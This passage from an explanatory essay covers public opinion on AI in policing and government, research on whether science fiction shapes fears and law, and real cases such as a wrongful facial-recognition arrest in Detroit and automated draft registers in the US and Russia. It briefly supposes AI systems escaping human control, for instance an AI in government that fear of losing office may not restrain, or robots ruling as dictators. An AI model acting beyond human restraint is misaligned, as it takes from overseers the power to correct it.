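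But people can approve of a technology and still worry about it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* reports that 39 per cent were concerned about facial recognition in policing. If this figure and the 91 per cent who saw a benefit cover the same people, at least 30 per cent of them saw a benefit and were also concerned (91 + 39 − 100). Someone could reasonably want the police to find a murderer and still worry that they will stop the wrong man.

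Concern was higher than average among Asian people, at 52 per cent, and Black people, at 57 per cent. One likely explanation is that they expect the police to stop them more often, whether or not a machine is involved, though these figures alone cannot confirm it.

Some of the approval may depend on a mistaken belief that strict rules already govern police facial recognition. In June 2025 King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK*, a survey of over 2,000 adults conducted with the civil liberties organisation Liberty, found significant gaps in people's awareness of how little the technology is regulated.

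The approval is also for something milder than a robot that seizes people. The government report describes a tool that lets an officer photograph a person with a mobile phone and check the face against a police database without first taking the person into custody. This may spare some people a trip to the police station.

Americans distinguish more sharply between the kinds of work AI might do. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults, conducted in June 2025, that asked how large a role AI should play in ten areas. Seventy per cent accepted at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefits claims, and 61 per cent accepted one in identifying crime suspects, though only 23 per cent wanted AI to play a big role in identifying suspects. For decisions about how to govern the country,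 27 per cent accepted some role and 60 per cent wanted none.

People seem more willing to let a machine pick people for the police to investigate than to let it decide public questions. This fits both the fear of machine rule and the wish to keep a human judge found in the experiments on robot courts. But someone the machine picks may struggle to persuade the officers that it was wrong, as Walter Child does in Dickson's story.

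The survey also asked about selecting people for juries. A third accepted some role for AI, and 47 per cent wanted none. Of the survey's ten areas, jury selection comes closest to conscription in the wider sense, because jury service is compulsory and a jury summons resembles the one Norman Muller receives from Multivac in "Franchise". But many people were probably thinking about a fair trial for the defendant rather than about being summoned themselves. None of the ten areas covers arrest or detention.

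When Kennedy and his colleagues let people explain their fears, robot police were not among the main themes. Fifty-seven per cent of Americans rated the risks of AI to society as high. The most common reason, given by 27 per cent of that group, was that AI would weaken human abilities and connections. Seventeen per cent of the group, or about one in ten of all adults, mentioned people's ability to control AI, and 11 per cent mentioned crime and other misuse. One man was afraid that with faked voices and likenesses "innocent people could be framed". Readers of "Computers Don't Argue" might also fear a false record, but the man was afraid of criminals creating one deliberately.

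Fifty-seven per cent of Americans also said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and 61 per cent wanted more control. We cannot tell from these answers whether people blame the machines, the companies or the government.

People's trust in their government to regulate AI varies widely between countries. In an international survey, Pew Research Center (2025) found that 89 per cent of adults in India trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44 per cent in the United States and 22 per cent in Greece. Greeks and Indians might therefore have very different opinions of police machines, even if they had seen the same films.

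Trust also depends on who is in power. With a Republican in the White House, 54 per cent of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats and Democratic leaners. Someone who doubts that the government can regulate AI safely has little reason to trust it to arrest people with machines, although the two tasks are different.

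## Whether the stories change opinion and law

Stories about machine authority may cause some of the public's fear, even if they are a poor record of it. In a passage quoted by Lawyers, Guns & Money (2018), the political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave suggest that people build "synthetic experiences" out of what they read and watch, and that these affect how they understand the world and act in politics. They reject the idea that audiences discard a story's fiction and keep only its facts. Someone who has seen *RoboCop* but never met a police robot might draw on ED-209's shooting of Kinney as if it were a past experience.

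### An experiment on "killer robots"

In 2018 Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, published a study in *International Studies Quarterly* testing whether science fiction influences views on autonomous weapons. These weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Campaigners for a treaty against them call them "killer robots", and the campaigners' opponents accuse them of using Hollywood to frighten people.

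Young and Carpenter explain in Good Authority that they showed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, including several with killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half the sample answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that science fiction would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered afterwards. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" affected people's responses.

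Neither the label nor the reminder changed opinion across the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and their opposition was stronger if they were asked about films first, but this was true only of the most devoted fans.

The researchers did not randomly assign people to be fans, so the difference between fans and other people could have many causes. Perhaps people who already distrust military technology enjoy films in which it goes wrong. Fans who had just thought about films were more opposed than other fans, and this is better evidence of an effect because the researchers controlled the order of the questions. But a list of titles is a much weaker stimulus than a film, and a result found only in one small group is more likely to be a fluke than one found in the whole sample. All the answers also came from a single survey, so they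 cannot show whether the effect lasted.

Young and Carpenter think most Americans oppose autonomous weapons because of the weapons themselves. Few of the people they surveyed mentioned science fiction when explaining their views. Carpenter had found earlier that calling the weapons "killer robots" did not increase opposition, and concluded that campaign groups were voicing public concern rather than creating it.

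Another possibility is that Americans had already heard about so many killer robots that one more mention made no difference. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, quote a student in Budapest who said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." It would be hard to find a proper comparison group, because it would have to consist of people who had never heard of the Terminator.

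### Fans who fear robots and fans who like them

Other surveys link science fiction with both fear and enthusiasm. In May 2015 the Chapman Survey of American Fears asked 1,541 adults how afraid they were of artificial intelligence and of robots that make their own decisions. About a quarter were afraid. Those who watched more science fiction were slightly more afraid, though the question about viewing also covered superheroes, vampires and zombies. The correlation was 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. After the researchers allowed for age, sex, education, income and employment, viewing habits explained another 0.4 per cent of the differences in fear.

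Riek, Adams and Robinson studied 287 people in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*. Those who had seen more of 12 robot films had more positive attitudes to robots, especially if they had seen *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* or *Wall-E*. In a national survey reported by the University of Delaware, 67 per cent of Americans who often watched science fiction wanted more work on developing AI, compared with 55 per cent of those who didn't watch it.

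These results can all be true. A person can be afraid of a robot that makes its own decisions and still want more research on AI. People who like technology may also choose to watch films about it, in which case the films have not changed their minds. Frightening stories do not always turn fans against the technology they show. In February 2024, Americans who watched more science fiction were more likely to support technology for uploading human minds to computers, although an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* shows a man using it to imprison minds as servants.

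### Brief effects and lasting ones

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that was also part of the March 2020 Delaware survey. One group of participants read that AI could improve lives, another read that it "could spell the end of humanity", a third read both statements, and a fourth read neither. Within each group, some people also saw pictures of virtual assistants, real personal robots, or the Terminator and Ultron, a murderous robot from the *Avengers* films.

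The pictures had no clear effect by themselves. On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI was lowest (2.22) among people who got both the warning and the pictures of film robots, and highest (2.70) among those who got the hopeful statement and the pictures of virtual assistants. A film image may therefore strengthen an argument someone is already making, at least for the few minutes the survey lasted.

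Only one of these experiments used a whole film and questioned people again later. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 young adults to watch either *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief and his service robot, or a comedy about a time machine. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea afterwards of what a humanlike robot is. People with a clearer idea tended to feel a stronger personal connection to such robots, and those who felt more connected tended to be more willing to buy or use one. The pattern held two weeks later. However, the researchers randomised only the choice of film, so the links between ideas, feelings and willingness are correlations.

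*How multimodal narrative and visual representations of human-like service robots shape attitudes* describes a 2025 experiment that used videos and short written scenes. Participants' negative attitudes to robots fell by 0.41 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider a small to medium change.

The experimental evidence that stories can make people friendlier to robots is thus at least as good as the evidence that stories make people fear them. But Frank's robot is there to look after him, and none of these experiments used a story about a machine that arrests, detains or conscripts anyone. They also cannot measure the effect of watching such stories for decades.

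Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students, half before ChatGPT appeared and half after, and asked them to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely. Fifty mentioned science fiction without being asked about it. Many described the bad future easily, and one imagined robots ruling as dictators over people who survived in small settlements. The good futures were vaguer, with better hospitals and robots that did the washing-up.

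When Vicsek and Pinter asked the students what they expected, most thought that the films exaggerated or that such events were one or two centuries away. Students interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied less on films and more on their own experience of AI. This evidence suggests that fiction affects what people can picture more than what they predict. However, sixty students in one city are not a representative sample, and asking people to imagine a terrible future is likely to make them think of films.

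Some people blame films for their fears. One person quoted in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and robots in healthcare in the general population* was sensibly tentative about the link: "Because of sci-fi movies I have a fear of AI, maybe this."

### Burgess on fear and the rule of law

A story could also affect the law by changing what lawyers think it is for. In *The Rule of Law, Science Fiction and Fears of Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2022) argues that stories may change lawyers' view of the rule of law, the principle that a state must not use its power arbitrarily.

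Burgess first argues from history that fear shaped the accounts of the rule of law that people still use. John Locke, writing around 1680, feared that a Catholic king would seize people's property by decree, so he wanted government by settled, published laws. In the late nineteenth century, A. V. Dicey feared that officials were taking decisions away from the courts. Friedrich Hayek, in the 1940s, feared totalitarian control and wanted rules predictable enough for people to plan around the government. These three are only half of the six thinkers Burgess treats as central, but he claims only that fear was one influence among others.

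Burgess next claims that science fiction increases the fear of AI. His main evidence is film rankings: by his count, AI endangers people in four of the top five science fiction films on *Empire* magazine's list and in six of the top ten on the website Rotten Tomatoes. This shows that many popular films feature dangerous machines, but not that they make audiences more afraid. Young and Carpenter's results, from four years earlier, are evidence against a large effect on the general public. Burgess often makes the weaker claim that the films are "capable of" creating fear, which is easier to accept.

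The argument also depends on people fearing AI in government in particular. Burgess imagines three cases. In the mildest, an AI drafts bills for a human parliament to vote on. In another, it adds drugs to a list of banned substances, and people can only review its decisions afterwards. In the most extreme, AI systems replace the legislators altogether. He expects all three to cause fear but does not test this. The 2025 Pew survey, in which most Americans wanted AI to have no role in governing the country, supports him better than the film rankings do, but it does not show that films caused this view.

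Burgess concludes from these claims that fear of AI, heightened by fiction, may shape later accounts of the rule of law. The comparison with Locke and Hayek is imperfect because they feared real kings and dictators. To complete the comparison, Burgess would need an example of a legal principle that grew out of fear of something fictional.

One of his points does not depend on fiction. Just as prison would not deter an AI henchman, the prospect of losing office may not restrain an AI in government. If it does not, lawyers would need another way to restrain the AI.

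### *Minority Report* and predictive policing

People often use stories as shorthand in public debate. In Philip K. Dick's "The Minority Report" (1956), three mutants called precogs foresee crimes, and machines turn their babble into cards with the names of future criminals, whom the police send to a detention camp. John Anderton, who founded the system, reads a card predicting that he will murder a retired general called Kaplan.

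The police treat a forecast as reliable if two of the three precogs agree. Anderton discovers that the precogs in his case foresaw three different futures, because reading the forecast changed what he would do. One saw him kill Kaplan. Another saw him read that forecast and decide not to kill him. The third saw him learn that Kaplan planned to use the failed prediction to discredit the police and return the army to power, and then kill Kaplan after all. Anderton shoots Kaplan to save the system and goes into exile.

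Steven Spielberg's film *Minority Report* (2002) reverses this ending. Its hero exposes a murder that the head of the programme has covered up, and the government closes the programme and releases its prisoners. People who compare a police programme to *Minority Report* usually mean it as a criticism, which fits the film much better than the story. Jon Cohen, one of the screenwriters, told the ABA Journal that he constantly hears people refer to it, always with a sense of "future dread".

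Companies that sell crime-prediction software have had to answer comparisons with *Minority Report*. Jeff Brantingham, an anthropologist who helped develop PredPol, said it was not *Minority Report* because it predicted where and when crimes were likely, not who would commit them. In 2023 Brian MacDonald, the head of the company behind PredPol, by then called Geolitica, made the same distinction in the ABA Journal, saying that its forecasts used the type, place and time of reported crimes and "No names". The lawyer David Colarusso thinks the comparison fits bail better, because a court deciding whether to release a defendant before trial is also dealing with someone who may not have committed a crime.

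The comparison with *Minority Report* can help the companies, because they can truthfully say that their products are not like the film without addressing whether those products are biased. Spielberg's precogs are nearly always right, so the film is mostly about whether the police may lock up a person for a crime he really would have committed. Nicholson Price, a law professor whom the ABA Journal also interviewed, objects that real programs learn from records of where the police have been, so they can repeat the biases of earlier policing.

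European law makes a similar distinction between people and places. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict, solely from a person's profile or personality traits, whether that person will commit a crime, but it does not ban forecasts about places. The Act's stated justification is the presumption of innocence, which is far older than Spielberg's film, so the ban need not be a response to the film.

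Carpenter points out in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus* that scholars often assert a link between popular culture and global policy but seldom examine it with observational data. One of the clearest cases of a film influencing policy is domestic. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into a military computer that controls America's nuclear missiles and nearly starts a war. According to Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), Ronald Reagan watched the film in June 1983 and asked his senior general whether such a thing could happen. A week later the general told him the problem was much worse than he thought. Reagan signed a directive on computer security the following year.

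The film could affect policy without changing public opinion because President Reagan saw it. His directive dealt with protecting computers from intruders, but not with the film's other warning, about letting a computer control the missiles, which is closer to *Colossus*.

### Distraction and discussion

In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, was concerned that the most common stories about AI distort public debate. These stories tend to feature humanlike robots and extreme futures, so they can mislead people about what AI does and what the government should regulate. Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* agreed. One said that superintelligent machines are easy to picture and talk about, but are not necessarily the greatest risk. People who fear being arrested by robots may overlook programs that recommend who gets bail.

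*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested part of this concern with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI catastrophes, AI's present harms or its benefits, or read no headlines. The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. Those headlines did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which people considered more likely than catastrophes.

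The experiments are good evidence that people can worry about two things at once. They are weaker evidence that a parliament can address both, because its time for debate is limited. They also used headlines rather than films.

Vicsek and Pinter raise another problem, that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film. When someone warns about police robots that cannot refuse an order, people are likely to bring up *RoboCop*. But what sounds like a film changes over time, and some of the students thought recent progress had made science fiction more realistic.

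Defenders of these stories reply that people find it hard to discuss a danger they cannot picture. Project Ploughshares' *The 'Black Mirror' spectre and autonomous weapons* points out that armed forces already invent scenarios when they plan for future wars. The Canadian disarmament group thinks civilians should do the same to work out how to protect people.

Some support for this comes from outside science fiction. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), some Americans wrote a scenario, with help from an AI program, in which they had to wait 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. Others read a story about a girl cured of cancer, or used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The researchers concluded that a personalised scenario makes a remote policy risk feel closer.

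A scenario of this kind about predictive policing might follow a man whom officers stop every Friday because the program keeps sending them to his street, where they made a lot of arrests the year before. It would probably not include precogs.

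## Whether real automated enforcement resembles the stories

A realistic scenario about policing in 2026 would probably not include a robot that seizes people. Some legal scholars think the stories' main fault is that they do include one. These scholars trace lawyers' idea of a robot to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which factory-made workers exterminate humanity, and to Isaac Asimov's mostly obedient machines. In both, a robot has a single body and remains separate from the people around it. Most real automated systems run on many computers and databases, and people rely on them so constantly that it can be hard to tell where a person's decision ends and the system's begins. Lawyers who picture a humanoid robot may therefore write rules for a kind of machine that hardly exists and neglect the systems that everybody uses.

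This complaint applies to Gort, but less well to the stories as a whole. Forster's Machine has no identifiable body, and the machines in *Player Piano* run people's lives through punch cards, though the scholars could reply that far more lawyers have seen *RoboCop* than have read Forster.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, makes a similar point about police robots. In 2020 Knightscope had about a hundred security robots on duty in the United States. EFF pointed out that these robots patrolled for people who seemed suspicious and then called human officers, rather than carrying guns or kicking down doors themselves. EFF was still worried, because calling the police on someone can also get that person killed.

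In real systems, machines mostly do the selecting:

| | Who selects the person? | Who decides? | Who applies the force? | Who is answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dallas police robot, 2016** | Police officers | The police chief | A robot under an officer's control | The chief and his officers |
| **Patrol robots, 2025–26** | Cameras and software, or officers | Officers | Officers | The police force |
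| **Facial recognition arrest, Detroit, 2020** | Software, then an examiner and a witness | A detective and a magistrate | Officers | The city, after a lawsuit |
| **US automatic draft registration** | Data-matching software | Nobody, unless Congress authorises a draft | Nobody | The registration agency and Congress |
| **Russia's draft register** | Military offices, using a shared database | An official, or the system automatically | Border guards, and computers that block transactions | The military office, if an appeal succeeds |

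### Robots with an officer at the controls

In July 2016 Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas. After a standoff, the police chief, David Brown, decided to use a bomb-disposal robot to end it. *Policing Police Robots*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes how the police attached a pound of plastic explosive to the robot and detonated it, killing Johnson. It was the first time American police had deliberately used a robot to kill.

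The Dallas robot could not make its own decisions. ED-209 counts down and fires by itself, whereas Brown chose to kill Johnson and publicly defended the choice. In 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers involved. People still disagree about whether Brown was right, but it is clear that he made the decision. The most similar fictional machine is Hugo Gernsback's 1924 police automaton, which officers were to steer from a control car.

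In November 2022 San Francisco's supervisors, the city's elected legislators, voted to let the police use robots to kill in extreme cases. Some protesters carried signs comparing the policy to a film everyone had seen. The supervisors reversed their vote a week later.

Most police robots introduced since then do much less. At a festival in April 2025, Thai police displayed a humanlike robot that used facial recognition to alert officers to wanted people. In December 2025, police in Hangzhou, China, put a robot at a road junction to direct traffic and tell cyclists off for crossing the stop line. By late 2025, more than sixty bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada had the four-legged robot Spot, which they mostly send into places too dangerous for people.

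A 2026 publicity video closely resembles *RoboCop*. The Mexican city of Guadalupe had bought four-legged robots to help with security at the football World Cup. In the video, a robot climbs stairs with difficulty, meets an armed man and orders him through a loudspeaker to put down his weapon. ED-209 gives Kinney the same order in the film, but the Mexican robot's main job was to send live pictures to officers before they went in.

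A Chinese robot called AnBot comes nearer to making an arrest. It has a mechanical arm that can grab people, whereas Gernsback's automaton had no hands. According to *Policing Police Robots*, AnBot patrols by itself, but a remote operator has to tell it to use the arm or its electrical riot-control device.

The films also leave out surveillance, the work that patrol robots do best. Knightscope's machines can read number plates and detect smartphones. In material that EFF quotes, Knightscope said its robot records any device that sends out a Wi-Fi signal within nearly 500 feet, including how long the device stays and how often it has been there recently. These robots are much less frightening to meet than RoboCop, but they can record a person's phone without the person knowing. A protester who is relieved to meet one instead of an officer with a baton may therefore be easier to identify afterwards.

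Somebody also has to decide what a patrol robot should treat as suspicious. If the designers choose hoods or running, the robot will report teenagers and joggers. EFF asks who would take the blame, and suspects that reprogramming the robot would be little comfort to someone it had wrongly reported. "Watchbird" expresses a similar worry, although Sheckley's birds act on their own instead of calling the police.

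For now, the decision to use force, which ED-209 makes itself in the film, is usually made by a human, who can refuse. But police robots may not always have an operator each. *Policing Police Robots* argues that robots save little labour if each needs its own operator, so a police force that wants the savings will have one officer supervise many. That officer would have only seconds to veto a use of force, and might not understand why the software had chosen its target.

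### An arrest in Detroit

Facial recognition software cannot physically seize anyone, but it has led police to arrest innocent people. Robert Williams was the first of them to become publicly known, and his case is among the best documented.

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. The shop's security contractor gave the police a copy of the surveillance video. In March 2019 an examiner at the Michigan State Police took a blurry still from it and used software to compare the thief's face with about 49 million photographs. The software produced a ranked list of 243 candidates, in which the photograph from an old driving licence of Williams's came ninth.

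The examiner picked out Williams and sent his picture to the Detroit police. The report carried a warning in capital letters that it was only a lead, not grounds for an arrest. A detective then put the picture in a set of six and showed the set to an employee of the security contractor. She had seen the thief only in the same video, but she chose Williams, and a magistrate signed a warrant.

In January 2020 officers handcuffed Williams on his front lawn while his wife and two small daughters watched. They kept him in a cell overnight. When detectives showed him a still of the thief the next day, he held it beside his face and said it was not him. One detective said the computer must have got it wrong. Williams posted a bond and was released that evening, about thirty hours after the arrest. Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later.

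At least four people could have prevented this. The examiner, the witness, the detective and the magistrate all looked at some of the evidence, and each added to the next one's confidence, much as the offices in "Computers Don't Argue" do. But the witness's choice was very weak evidence. Suppose that only one stranger in a million looks as much like the blurry still as the thief does. A collection of 49 million photographs will contain about 49 of these strangers, and the software is designed to find them. A witness who agrees that one of them resembles the man in the video confirms only that the software found a lookalike.

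Nobody asked Williams where he was at the time of the theft, though his answer would have been a useful independent check. He could have told the detective that he was driving home from work and had filmed himself singing in the car.

Unlike Dickson's hero, Williams found officials who could correct the record in time. After he had spent a night in custody, detectives were able to compare a photograph with his face. The prosecutor later apologised, and in June 2024 the city settled his lawsuit for $300,000. It also agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition result or a line-up that followed directly from one.

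No authority keeps an official count of these arrests. *The Washington Post* found at least eight in the United States by January 2025, and noted that police could probably have cleared most of those people before arresting them through basic work such as checking alibis. Later reports have brought the known total above ten. In one later case, New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. In another, police in Fargo, North Dakota, accused Angela Lipps of bank fraud. She spent more than five months in jail before her bank records helped show that she had been at home in Tennessee.

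The true number is probably higher, since many people never learn why the police suspected them. Still, these cases cannot show that the software makes more mistakes than human witnesses, whose errors have sent many innocent people to prison. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests after using live facial recognition between September 2024 and September 2025, with ten false alerts from more than three million faces. Its cameras compare passers-by with a list of thousands of wanted people, which produces far fewer chance resemblances than a search through 49 million photographs.

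These arrests fit the bureaucratic reading better than any other. Dickson's story also has a false match, people who trust the computer's output, and a slow correction. The officers in Detroit had plenty of discretion but deferred to the software, even though its own report included a warning not to rely on it. The fear of robot police assumes that human officers would use that discretion.

### Automatic draft registration in the United States

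On 18 December 2025 President Trump signed a defence act that will make the government, instead of young men themselves, responsible for registering them for a possible draft. The change is due to take effect on 18 December 2026 and covers nearly all men aged 18 to 25 living in the United States. The Selective Service System's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) describes a plan in which other federal agencies will send the agency data, algorithms will match the records, and staff will have a procedure for exceptions.

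Registered men could be conscripted only if Congress and the president authorised a draft, and nobody has had to join the American armed forces since 1973. According to the Selective Service System's *Annual Report to the Congress of the United States* (2026), a lottery based on year of birth would then choose the men. The military would examine them, and they could apply for deferments or exemptions. Conscientious objectors would do civilian work. The agency's proposed budget for 2027 would forbid it to spend any of the money on inducting people.

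Data matching is not AI. A program links a name and date of birth in one file to the same name and date in another, as clerks once did with card indexes, but faster. The agency does use AI, for example in its call-centre chatbots, and wants to use more for checking identities and detecting fraud, but it lists these projects separately from registration. Automatic registration is also not entirely new. ABC News' *What to know about the automatic system to register young men* (2026) reports that 46 states and territories already do it in some form, for instance when a man gets a driving licence.

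It is unclear how the agency will meet its deadline. It sent its proposed rules to the White House for review on 30 March 2026 and withdrew them on 23 July without explanation. Edward Hasbrouck (2026) suggests in *Selective Service Withdraws Proposed Rules for ‘Automatic’ Draft Registration* that the White House did not want to draw attention to the draft during an unpopular war with Iran. This is a guess, and Hasbrouck is a long-standing opponent of the draft who went to prison in the 1980s for organising resistance to registration.

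In November, El Cronista's *Automatic draft registration is set to start next month* reported that the agency had still not submitted new rules and that neither chamber's version of the next defence bill would delay the change. Men therefore had to keep registering themselves. In early December, *Automatic Selective Service System to begin this month*, by the Texas newspaper editor Collins, still gave 18 December as the starting date.

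The *Statement Opposing the “Automatic” Registration of Individuals for a Possible Military Draft* (2026), signed by about forty peace, religious and political groups, argues that if the government registers young men itself, they will lose the chance to show their opposition by staying off the list. Many now stay off it. Only 39.9 per cent of men registered on time at 18 in 2023, and although many sign up later, about four million of those aged 18 to 25 were missing from the list at the end of 2025.

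Waging Nonviolence's *Automatic draft registration undoes a victory decades in the making* (2026) interprets these men's absence from the list as a silent protest that has lasted 45 years. In the early 1980s the government prosecuted 20 men for refusing to register, and nine went to prison. All 20 had refused publicly, so other men learned that it was safer to stay quiet. The government has prosecuted nobody since 1986. On this account, the gaps in the list show politicians that a draft would fail. If software fills the gaps, politicians may plan a long war and discover only after it has begun that few people are willing to fight in it.

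The trouble with this argument is that a man who refuses to register looks exactly like one who forgot or never knew he had to. A man who forgets can lose his eligibility for most federal jobs. Roll Call's *Automatic draft registration, recruiting tweaks included in NDAA* (2025) reports that Chrissy Houlahan, a Democratic member of Congress who championed automatic registration, argues that the government should do the paperwork. Many of the four million would presumably welcome the change. Hasbrouck himself accepts in *House and Senate Agree To Make Draft Registration ‘Automatic’* (2025) that automatic registration would not make an actual draft any harder to resist.

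The objection is stronger when it concerns a man's conscience rather than his message to politicians. FCNL, the Quakers' lobbying organisation in Washington, argues in *Automatic Draft Registration* (2026) that young men will lose the chance to decide for themselves whether registering is wrong. The new law lets a man take his name off the list only if he should not have been on it, so an objector cannot remove his. He loses the chance to refuse earlier, at less risk to himself. He can still refuse to serve if a draft comes, but by then he will face an order to report, and perhaps a trial.

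The list may also contain mistakes. The government has to determine each man's immigration status and his sex as recorded at birth, and federal files do not always contain either. FCNL expects some exempt people to end up on the list without knowing it. This is a minor problem now but would become serious if the government used the list for a draft.

A draft by lottery would have little in common with *Player Piano*, but one recent exercise came closer to the novel. Hasbrouck reports that in January 2026 the agency rehearsed a draft of people with special skills, such as welders, linguists and robot technicians, and that this draft might include women and people up to the age of 45. Congress has not authorised such a draft, but its planners would choose people for their usefulness, as Vonnegut's machines do.

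### Russia's register and its penalties

Russia's electronic draft register resembles the stories much more closely, because the government attaches penalties to it and is using it during a war. In 2022, when Russia called up reservists to fight in Ukraine, a man who ignored the summons risked a fine of at most 3,000 roubles. Meduza's *Putin dismisses talk of another mobilization as ‘nonsense’* (2026) describes how the authorities have since closed such loopholes. A law of April 2023 introduced restrictions on people who fail to respond to a summons. The maximum fine rose to 30,000 roubles that October, though ignoring a mobilisation summons is still not a crime.

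The register holds each man's address, employer, education, tax and pension records, medical data and court history, according to The Moscow Times (2025). It also records summonses, which the authorities can send through the government's online services portal. An electronic summons has the same legal force as a paper one, so a man can no longer avoid being served by not answering the door.

Some of the penalties take effect before a conscript has done anything wrong. The Moscow Times reported in 2025 that a man was banned from leaving the country seven days after a summons appeared in his account. By late November 2026, Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, described a ban that starts on the day the summons appears in the public register. Meduza's *St. Petersburg man barred from leaving Russia after receiving draft notice* (2026) describes a conscript who was banned this way. In early April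 he received a notice to attend a medical examination on the 29th, and the travel ban appeared in the register at the same time. He had more than three weeks before the examination, but officials at Minsk airport twice turned him away from international flights.

The ban resembles the pre-emptive arrests in fiction because it punishes a man for an evasion he may never commit. It is much milder than Philip K. Dick's detention camp, since the man can still go anywhere in Russia. It is also far cruder than the precogs' predictions, because it treats everyone with a summons as likely to flee instead of forecasting what each person will do.

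If a summoned man misses the appointment and has not come forward within 20 days, he also may not drive, register a car, take out a loan, set up as a sole trader or register a property sale, according to Klerk.ru. Other organisations do much of the enforcing. UA.News' *Russian real estate agents have begun demanding extracts from the summons registry* reports that the state property registry automatically refuses transfers by men on the list. At least 15 estate agency chains and regional firms therefore ask for an extract from the summons registry before a sale, often from the buyer as well as the seller.

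The register generates the decision to impose the later restrictions, but a military commissar, the head of the local draft office, must sign it electronically before it takes effect. It is hard to tell how much thought commissars give each decision before signing. On the morning of 30 November 2026, dozens of men contacted a Russian organisation for conscientious objectors about restrictions, and some of them had missed their appointments as long ago as January. This suggests that offices were working through a backlog, which rarely allows careful consideration of individual cases.

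The register also contains mistakes of the kind Dickson imagined. UNN's *In Russia, reservists have begun facing restrictions on leaving the country* (2026) describes a 24-year-old reservist from the Rostov region who answered a summons in November 2025. Staff at the military office pasted a mobilisation order into his papers, but the register still listed him as having failed to appear, and the office restricted his travel on that basis. He found out at passport control in Krasnodar while trying to fly abroad.

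Checking the register before travelling does not always help. In UNN's *In Russia, conscripts are effectively not allowed to leave the country* (2026), a man checked it before a flight from Moscow to Yerevan and found no restrictions. Border officials told him that he was banned, and the ban appeared in the register a few minutes later. Between 18 and 31 August, 73 conscripts who had tried to leave contacted the Russian human rights project that reported his case. Of these, 50 had got out and 23 had been turned back. Men who are turned back are more likely to ask for help, so their proportion may be lower among conscripts in general, but the system still fails to stop some conscripts from leaving.

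In December 2026, women with computing degrees from a Moscow university received electronic notices to register for military service. Russian law allows the military to register women with certain skills, although it does not conscript them. When the women asked what the notices meant, one was told to come in to check her personal details and another was told that the message was a mistake, according to Fakti.bg's *Russia Sends Military Registration Notices to Women with IT Degrees*. But the notices warned them of restrictions if they did not come in.

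The register has no goals of its own, and nothing in it needs to be intelligent. Officials designed the penalties to fill the army's ranks, so the register is closer to Norbert Wiener's fear of the people who use a machine than to *Colossus*. The penalties also spare the authorities from having to bring a man in by force, because he cannot drive, borrow money or sell his flat until he reports to the military office himself. He can appeal through the same portal that delivered the summons, and sometimes in court. But if he had no good reason for missing the appointment, he may have to go to the military office in person to get the restrictions lifted, according to Klerk.ru.
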